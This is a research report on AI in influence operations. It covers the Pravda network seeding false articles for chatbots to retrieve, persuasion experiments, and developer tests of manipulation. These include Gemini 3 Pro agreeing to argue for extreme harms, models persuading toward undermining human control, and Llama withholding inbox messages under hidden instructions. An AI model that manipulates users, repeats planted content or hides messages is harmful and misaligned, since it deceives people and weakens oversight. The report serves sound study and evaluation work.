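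It is hard to tell whether the vaccine campaign changed anyone's mind. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow at first, but doses were scarce and an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made people wary. American operators used fake personas in the campaign years before better ones appeared on the special operations wish list.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. It had about 150 sites in early 2025. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, which led researchers to suspect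 LLM grooming, in which articles are published for chatbots to pick up. At least one Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, has had the same idea, since it planned to "train" AI platforms on edited articles.

A false article can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The developer may have included it in the model's training text, where its claim competes with everything else written on the subject. Or the chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question. Search is the easier way in, because a new article can turn up within days and competes only with the other results for that query. A tester can tell the two apart by asking the same question with search switched off.

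In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each story in three ways: neutrally, with the falsehood assumed to be true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33 per cent of 450 answers, or roughly 150. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, so most of the answers that repeated a falsehood did not cite the network, and the claims could have come from elsewhere.

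*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning about the source. The references were concentrated on obscure topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attribute them to these gaps in coverage, which they call "data voids", rather than to successful grooming.

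Both results could be true of the same chatbot. Suppose it repeats a falsehood in 40 per cent of answers on topics where Pravda is almost the only source, and in 2 per cent of answers on other topics (the numbers are invented). An audit would report a rate of about 32 per cent if 80 per cent of its questions were on the Pravda-dominated topics, but about 6 per cent if only 10 per cent were.

NewsGuard's headline rate also depends on how the questions are worded. A neutral question measures what an ordinary user is likely to see. A request to write an article based on a false story mostly measures whether the chatbot will follow a bad instruction, which it might do with no exposure to Pravda's content. Combining the two in one percentage mixes up a model's propensity with its capability. NewsGuard's approach is useful for finding weak spots, but the rate is a poor estimate of how often people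 get Russian propaganda from a chatbot.

Leading chatbots still repeat falsehoods planted by states. AI Uniti's *State of Narrative Attack* (2026), a vendor's report from July, cites NewsGuard audits in which they did so in 15 to 56 per cent of tests. This wide range is another reason not to quote a single rate without the questions used in the test.

The data void explanation is only partly reassuring, because an operator can create a void by inventing an event. No honest outlet will have written about something that did not happen, so for a few hours or days the false articles may be the only ones a chatbot can find. The network also reacts to real events. Sadowski and Wahlstrom note that it briefly pushed stories about a Russian drone incursion into Poland alongside other covert Russian activity. An officer or journalist who consults a chatbot during such an incident does so when the risk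 of a false answer is highest, and an average rate over a year of ordinary questions would hide that risk.

None of these audits measured how many people ask such questions, whether users believed the answers, or whether the answers changed their decisions.

### Which capabilities have appeared

| Capability valued in the texts | Seen in use with AI? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Many automated or fake accounts | Yes, with little authentic engagement | Chinese "cyber special operations"; Malaysian system |
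| Personas that hold long conversations | Yes, on a small scale | The cloned Iranian activist; recruitment in Syria |
| Profiling and tailored messages | Yes | The same two cases; Malaysian constituencies |
| Forged voices and video | Yes, in large numbers | Storm-1516; Operation Overload |
| Planting material in AI systems | Yes, mainly on neglected topics | Pravda network |
| Delaying a decision with contradictory reports | No public case | None |
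| Predicting how a commander will respond to a false report | No public case | None |

The AI capabilities used in observed campaigns are mostly those that Chinese authors asked for, though the users were often Russians, Iranians or private firms. No public case shows AI being used for the two capabilities that Russian theory depends on most, predicting an opponent's reasoning and supplying the right premise. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders can search platforms for traces of fake accounts, but a military staff deceived by a false report might never find out, and would have good reason to keep quiet if it did.

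Profiling also leaves few public traces. A social media company can find almost no evidence that operators used a model to read thousands of messages and decide whom to approach.

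## Experiments on how far AI changes minds

Investigators who uncover an influence campaign can count its posts and views, but they can't tell what its readers would have thought without it. Experimenters can estimate this because they decide who talks to the AI and who doesn't. Their experiments are somewhat less realistic, though, because most participants are paid volunteers, who give a chatbot far more attention than people usually give a stranger's post.

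### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, each participant rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns participants to two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI that argues for the statement, while the control group chats with an AI about something non-political. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversations they had, so researchers take the gap between the two average final ratings as the effect. In some trials, they contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the gap remains.

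If the control group ends at 50 on average and the treatment group at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in five may have moved 50 points while the rest didn't move, so the result doesn't mean that the AI won over a tenth of the group. Other researchers measure the share of people who support a policy. In their studies, a 10-point effect means that this share is 10 points higher than in the control group, so it is not comparable to a 10-point difference in average scores.

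### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. Most observed campaigns publish posts and articles, so figures from conversations probably overstate what those campaigns achieve per reader.

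The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| What changed | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
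| An instruction to argue from facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, affected persuasion more than model size did. This weakens the case for limiting persuasion by controlling only the largest models. When the second model chose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who already runs open-weight models privately, as one Chinese user told ChatGPT they did, could in principle do the same. But the researchers trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions, and an influence unit would first have to collect similar data.

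The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to be what changed people's opinions, because a model told to invent information made more of them but changed opinions no more. Under the definitions used here, a model could therefore become more manipulative without becoming more effective at changing opinions, and counting its lies would be a poor way to measure its effect on people.

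Lin and colleagues published related trials in Nature in December 2025, on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 American election, bots supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and bots supporting Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A covert operator would not give that warning, so the effect in a real campaign might be larger or smaller. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that chatbots often outperformed television advertisements, but Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments on other people.

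Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, testing seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so their larger effect may be partly due to people spending more time with them.

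Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on how much facts matter. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as the Science trials. Compared with a plain instruction, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across the conversations, changes of opinion had no clear association with sources and numbers, but they did with calls to act, such as signing a petition. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action to people it has already won over. The effect of the instruction is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. An evaluator who tried only the fact-heavy instruction would have measured about half the effect GPT-5 had with the plain one.

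### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. They included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

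The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. The researchers then let the debaters study the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. After that, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human speed and length. Normally it answered almost instantly with 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claims from that of speed or length. The AI always had the fact-heavy instruction in these contests, so the researchers could not see how the same models would have done with a plain one.

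This result bears on the false personas that Chinese authors want. An account posing as a neighbour cannot believably send 300 well-sourced words within a second of every message, so it has to give up much of the AI's advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, at very little cost. An operator could run thousands of these accounts, so the main gain would be in the number of conversations.

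The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the opinion trials for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. One conversation can evidently have a small effect months later, but someone who wants a lasting change would probably have to hold repeated conversations. These trials do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

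The newest models in this study were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones. If the earlier relationship still holds, each tenfold increase in computing power would add only a point or two. A change in post-training could add more, and outsiders cannot predict that gain from a model's size.

### Opinions and actions

Soldiers who doubt their government may still fight, and citizens who already support a movement may do nothing for it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore measured what people did as well as what they thought. After talking to an AI, British participants could leave the survey and sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

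The researchers found no correlation between how much the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signatures, either across 15 combinations of model and instruction or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the fact-heavy strategy was one of the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

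The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, while most of the signatures it gained came from people who already agreed. The PLA authors who wanted to reinforce "information cocoons" were thinking of such people, and a test that measures only changes of opinion would record little effect from that kind of campaign. Evaluators also have reason to measure actions because NATO's doctrine aims at behaviour.

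The 2026 contest with canvassers also measured an action, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Signing a petition or making a small gift takes little sacrifice, so an AI that can persuade people to do these things may not be able to persuade a soldier to desert.

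### Does it help to know the person?

Many fears about AI persuasion, and much of the Chinese writing on "precision" attacks, rest on the assumption that a message works better when its author knows the reader. The evidence appears to conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters basic personal information about their opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the study's main result, which is that among 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

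Salvi and colleagues also express this as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds, which sounds much larger. Odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 1.81 to 1, or 81 per cent better than even. This does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81 per cent more minds. The figure also combines two advantages, because one side both was an AI and had the personal information.

The Science trials measured the second advantage, personal information, by comparing AI that had it with AI that did not. Depending on the experiment, the information included participants' initial opinions, their reasons for holding them, and nine details such as age, gender and party. It added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. This is the better test of what the information adds, but it may understate the value of knowing someone, since a chatbot without a profile still reads and answers the person's replies.

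Researchers also mean different things by personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies use only opinions or demographic details, and cites an argument that personality traits or moral values would work better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier study found messages matched to psychological profiles worked better than generic ones. The disagreement may shrink once researchers compare the same kinds of data.

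| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic personal details | Humans without the details | AI ahead in 64.4 per cent of untied comparisons |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Science trials | Opinions, reasons, demographic and political details | AI without them | 0.43 points more persuasive |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | AI without them | More persuasive, but only 24 participants |

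None of these studies tests the profiling that military texts describe. A profile of the kind GoLaxy advertises would draw on years of posts and contacts, and operators could use it to decide whom to approach and when. The trials measure only whether a profile improves the message. If 20 of the 1,000 members of a chat group would cooperate when asked, an operator who approached 20 members at random would find 0.4 cooperative people on average (the numbers are invented). If profiles picked out 50 members, including 10 of the cooperative ones, approaching 20 of those 50 would find four on average, ten times as many with the same message. A trial that assigns people to messages at random removes this gain by design. To measure it, researchers would have to let the model choose whom to contact and compare its choices with random ones.

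*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Krewson's smartwatch scenario. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which in some conversations secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

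The sample is tiny, and the comparison has a flaw. When the chatbot received the data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, but it got no such instructions without the data. It asked fewer questions when it had both, so a more assertive style might explain the result. The researchers could check by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. The study also tests how a chatbot adapts during a conversation, whereas Krewson's imagined actor chooses when to start one.

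### False identities and false crowds

A persona is useful to an operator if people trust it more than they would trust an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) tested this on 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. An AI argued against the belief, and was introduced to some people as an AI and to others as a human expert. It worked equally well under both labels. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment but concludes that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", so the human label may sometimes help. Both experiments gave people a reason to listen from the start. Neither measured whether a persona helps get a reply at all, which is mostly what an operator posing as a neighbour needs.

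AI can also pass for someone its audience knows. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026) had a model answer audience questions in the style of well-known guests on a BBC political programme, then showed the real and imitated answers to a representative sample of 948 Britons. They rated the imitations more authentic, relevant and coherent. The study measured credibility, not changes of belief. Also, unlike a survey participant, an officer who receives an odd order can phone the supposed sender to check it.

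The networks of accounts in Chinese proposals would also work by making an opinion look common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could enter communities and fake a consensus, but they don't test this in an experiment. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, provide some experimental evidence. They put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. In one version all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout, in another only one did, and in a third the disagreement spread from one agent to all three.

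On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants held their original views more firmly, especially when the agents sounded scripted and seemed to be pressuring them as a group. Using several clumsy personas could therefore strengthen the view they argue against. Lee and Lee didn't test a single agent, so they can't show how much the effect depends on using three agents rather than one.

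People also knew that they were chatting with AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed earlier findings on whether this matters. One study suggests that people treat AI as a search tool and don't take agreement among several AIs as extra evidence. If that is right, experiments in which people know the agents are AI underestimate what undisclosed agents could do. Agents may also influence people who only watch them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment in which seeing one robot persuade another changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did.

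*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,265 participants rated political statements that were either true or false, read responses from three other accounts and rated the statements again. In the treatment group, one account was an AI that adapted its sources and style to the reader, and the others were human. Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the AI and by 0.10 without it. About 70 per cent of the treatment group chose to follow the AI at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose views were closer to the AI's.

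An operator would value that last effect, because most observed campaigns were short of followers. But this AI always argued for the truth, and people who compare several answers may recognise a well-sourced one. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious version could spread falsehoods in the same way, but their experiment did not test this. It also did not include an unpersonalised AI for comparison, so it does not help settle the argument over personal data.

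Two further experiments address the question less directly. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) put people into an artificial social network full of AI personas and found that hostile exchanges heightened their emotions and their sense of belonging to a side. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group from zero to 75 per cent, which is a good way to find out how many false accounts it takes to influence a crowd. But the task was to agree on a description, which is very different from forming a political belief, and only six people took part at the highest share.

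### Predicting one person

Reflexive control depends on knowing how a particular opponent will react, and so do the simulated publics that the PLA and US Special Operations Command want to buy. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) gave 27 models a description of each of 1,511 Serbian participants and asked the models to predict whether that person would like, dislike, share, comment on or ignore a post. The models were right 70.7 per cent of the time.

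A program can score well on the first test by always guessing the most common reaction, so the researchers ran a second test with only two possible answers, like or dislike. They scored it on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.29, while a conventional program that analysed the words of the text scored 0.36. The models had apparently learned which posts people tend to like, but very little about the individuals. The researchers judge this result too weak for precise individual targeting.

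Someone planning a deception also has to predict how a new message will change the target's beliefs. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) asked 391 people for their views on topics such as universal basic income, showed them three messages from peers and asked again. For each person, the researchers built an AI simulation with the same starting opinion, personality and background, and showed it the same messages. The simulations struggled to reproduce how people's views changed. Predicting a decision to mobilise is a different and harder problem, so this result gives military staff little reason to trust such simulations for that purpose.

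Both studies gave the models fairly thin descriptions. An intelligence service might have years of a commander's orders, speeches and exercises, as the *PLA Daily* essay on command style suggested. More data could help, but a commander makes few major decisions for a model to learn from.

None of the experiments described here involves approaching a named official, keeping up a false identity for weeks or planting a false report in a headquarters. None tests whether contradictory messages delay a decision. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a real attempt. Researchers could use officers in a wargame instead, but the sample would be small and the players would know that the crisis is not real.

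### From a trial to a population

A large effect in a trial can become very small across a country. In a hypothetical case, an AI conversation has a 10-point effect on people who complete it. An operator reaches 1 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of those people finish the conversation, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts, about the share that remained after a month in the Science trials. The average lasting effect across the population is then 0.008 points.

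10 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.008 percentage points

In a country of 10 million, the operator reaches 100,000 people, and 20,000 of them finish. Those 20,000 end up with opinions 4 points from where they would have been, an average change of 0.008 points across the whole population. If only a seventh of the effect lasts, as in the follow-up of the 2026 trials, the average change is about 0.001 points.

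The calculation explains why reach usually matters more than eloquence in mass persuasion. Doubling either the conversation's effect or the number of people who finish it doubles the result, but an operator with almost no followers has much more room to increase the number of people. The 2026 studies similarly conclude that it is difficult to get people to engage outside a paid survey. The calculation leaves out people who quit early but still change their minds, and people who repeat the AI's arguments to friends. Including them would raise the total, though probably not enough to make it large.

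But the same calculation is misleading when the target is a small group. A committee of nine might support a policy by five votes to four. An operator approaches the five supporters and has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing each one's vote (again, invented numbers). The chance of changing at least one vote, and so the outcome, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The effect on average national opinion would be too small to measure.

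Most of the terms in the sum don't apply to a single decision-maker. The operator is trying to influence one person rather than a share of a population. An effect that fades within a month is no problem if the aim is to delay a mobilisation by a day. A 10-point change matters only if it is enough to change the person's decision, as in the example of the defender guarding north or south.

The 10 points are an average over volunteers, most of whom had no advisers and nothing at stake, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that AI has a 10 per cent chance of manipulating a general. To estimate that chance, researchers would need many decisions by people with training and information like a general's, only some of whom received the misleading message.

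## How developers and governments now test models for manipulation

A persuasion trial measures how much an AI changes people's minds, whether by fair or manipulative means. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether the model will manipulate people, with or without being told to, and whether manipulation makes it more persuasive. Google DeepMind has studied these questions with human participants and uses similar tests to evaluate its own models. Some other developers test much less, and OpenAI has stopped counting persuasion among the severe risks it tracks.

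### A study with 10,101 people

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India. Each experiment dealt with public policy, finance or health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

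The researchers gave Gemini its goal in two ways. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Comparing the two shows what effect telling the model to manipulate has beyond that of ordinary one-sided advice.

Participants also had chances to act. In the policy experiments they could agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments they could give up a bonus for a trial supply of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

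The researchers measured efficacy by counting how many people moved to Gemini's side of the midpoint, how many became surer of a view they already held, and how many acted. They reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 30 of 100 people change sides after reading the cards and 50 of 100 after talking to Gemini (the numbers are invented). The odds are 30 to 70 in the first group and 50 to 50 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.3. A move from 45 to 55 counts as changing sides, but a larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't. That would suit a decision that changes at the midpoint, but the defender's choice between north and south changed at 37.5 per cent.

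To score propensity, the researchers looked for eight techniques, including appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises, inventing urgency and disparaging other groups. A second language model read Gemini's replies in the policy experiments and marked those that contained at least one of them. The researchers had compared this model's judgments with human ratings of 499 replies.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
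|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed sides, became surer or agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people changed sides, became surer or staked money | More people became surer |
| Health | With explicit steering, more changed sides; without it, fewer became surer | More people changed sides |

Gemini used at least one of the techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. In the policy experiments, it manipulated more than three times as often when told to, with no clear gain in results. Testers evidently can't judge how effective a model's manipulation will be from how often it manipulates.

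Some techniques may backfire. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

Results also differed by subject and country. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Its safety training may have made it stiff about medicine. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive, which gave Gemini a harder baseline to beat. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Evaluators therefore can't rely on tests of British volunteers to assess campaigns in Taiwan or the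 Central African Republic.

Akbulut and colleagues studied text conversations between one model and one person. They did not study groups, highly personalised methods or the use of AI to write campaign material, which is how most operators caught so far have used AI. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that the company would next study audio, video, images and AI agents. The company has also released its experimental materials, so other developers could run the experiments on their own models.

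### How Google judges a model

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy on severe risks in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. To reach this level, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations, and this must be reasonably expected to result in severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

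The company runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets below the critical level to leave a margin for progress. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment, with outside experts if needed. Before releasing a model that has reached the critical level to the public, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model is far below the critical level, the company may raise the alert threshold.

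This procedure handles uplift in two stages. To judge whether a model has reached the critical level, the company compares it with a world that has no generative AI, so everything the model adds counts. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached that level, the company also considers what other public models can do. It could therefore release a model that is dangerous by the first comparison because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

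The framework recommends only moderate security for a model at this level, partly because it assumes the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That assumption is reasonable for mass persuasion but much less reasonable for a false report in a crisis, because a general staff that it leads to delay mobilisation by one day may have no time to recover.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such test, a British study with 610 participants in which Gemini 3 Pro outperformed printed material on most measures. The model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company gave most weight to effectiveness, because the critical level concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve, and concluded that the model had not come near the alert threshold.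 It gave no number for that threshold, so outsiders can't check how near the model came.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, dispute the finding on efficacy. They point out that the estimated odds of changing sides more than doubled between the two models, but with enormous margins of error. They think the newer model is probably more persuasive and the study was too small to prove it. They are right that such a small study can't show that the two models are equally effective, but with margins that wide, the doubling is also weak evidence that the newer one is more persuasive. The larger experiments of 2026 don't resolve this, because they compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards, not with its predecessor.

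Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, including independent outside testing, up from about three in its earlier report.

### Will a model try?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether a model will *attempt* to persuade someone to join a terrorist group, because testing whether it succeeds with real people would be unethical. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which the model under test is asked to persuade another AI that plays a human user. The simulated user starts with little or no belief in a statement (0 to 20 on a 100-point scale). A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. Refusals are scored separately, and it doesn't matter whether the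 simulated user changes its mind.

The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases. Many of the models tested would refuse to help with a crime when asked directly, but would argue that somebody else should commit it.

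By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them, including mass murder and torture, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35 per cent. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences that called the exercise research and urged the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate fell to 75 per cent. When they set it to reason for longer, the rate fell to about 25 per cent. GPT and Claude stayed near zero at either reasoning setting.

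In a more reassuring result from Google's own report, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and got few overtly harmful responses. This need not conflict with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI directly instructs the model to persuade somebody, and a different kind of prompt may not expose the same weakness.

All three developers have released newer models since February, so these rates don't describe the models people use now. They still show that a developer can train a model to refuse almost every extreme request, and that a new version can be worse than the old one.

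For military influence, the middle categories matter more than the extreme ones, because the operators in known campaigns mostly wanted posts about tariffs, electricity prices or an unpopular politician. In August 2025 leading models attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics nearly every time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests about conspiracies and undermining human control. Refusing all political persuasion would be a poor solution, because a campaign volunteer may make the same request as a covert operator. Refusals also stop only people who depend on the model that refuses, and the operators behind the Takaichi campaign apparently did not depend on one.

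### Six models in six settings

A developer would find testing much easier if some models were simply more manipulative than others, whatever the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, found little sign of this. They ran 13,590 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. No people took part. The six settings were:

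- bargaining, where two copies of a model divide 100 tokens and can overstate how much they value them;
- a debate, where the model argues for a false claim before three AI jurors;
- a village fund, where a player can take from the common pool without contributing much;
- a sale, where a seller answers questions about a product that may be defective;
- a hiring committee, where one member has a secret tie to a candidate;
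- an email inbox, where an assistant has hidden instructions that discourage it from passing on messages about one topic.

The researchers also varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the rewards (from none to high), and the tasks (from ones that needed no manipulation to ones where honesty would probably fail).

They ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when allowed to, then compared the rankings from the first five settings. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debate ranked last in the sale.

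With only six models, each correlation is very rough. Two unrelated rankings of six would often give a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction by chance. The scores also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, as how far the jurors' beliefs moved, while the sale score counts the model's misleading or false answers. Two of the negative correlations, −0.54 and −0.60, involve the debate. Without those two pairs, the average correlation rises to about 0.21 across the other eight, which is still far too low for a general ranking.

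The conditions that mattered most also varied by setting. Rewards or permission had the most effect on models in bargaining and the village fund, while the difficulty of the case had the most effect in the debate, the sale and the committee. The researchers correctly predicted that the inbox would resemble bargaining and the village fund. They describe the split as robust, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard in a stricter test that accounted for the small number of tasks (p = 0.106).

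The inbox test comes closest to NATO's worry about the AI systems that officers rely on. Llama withheld messages on the unwelcome topic 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when its instructions forbade it to treat them differently. When the instructions permitted it, the gap rose to 72 points. Claude showed almost no gap under any instructions. But Claude ranked in the middle of the six models in the debate, sale and committee tests, so an evaluator who saw only the inbox results would wrongly rate it as exceptionally safe.

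A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a different task. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with human participants, where results in finance didn't predict results in health. The two studies have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. A developer that wants to know whether its model would mislead a commander has to test it in a setting that resembles a headquarters.

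### What other developers track

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds for severe harm. It chose to handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced much of the public evidence on real influence campaigns, but they begin only after misuse has started, so they can't show in advance how much a new model would help such campaigns.

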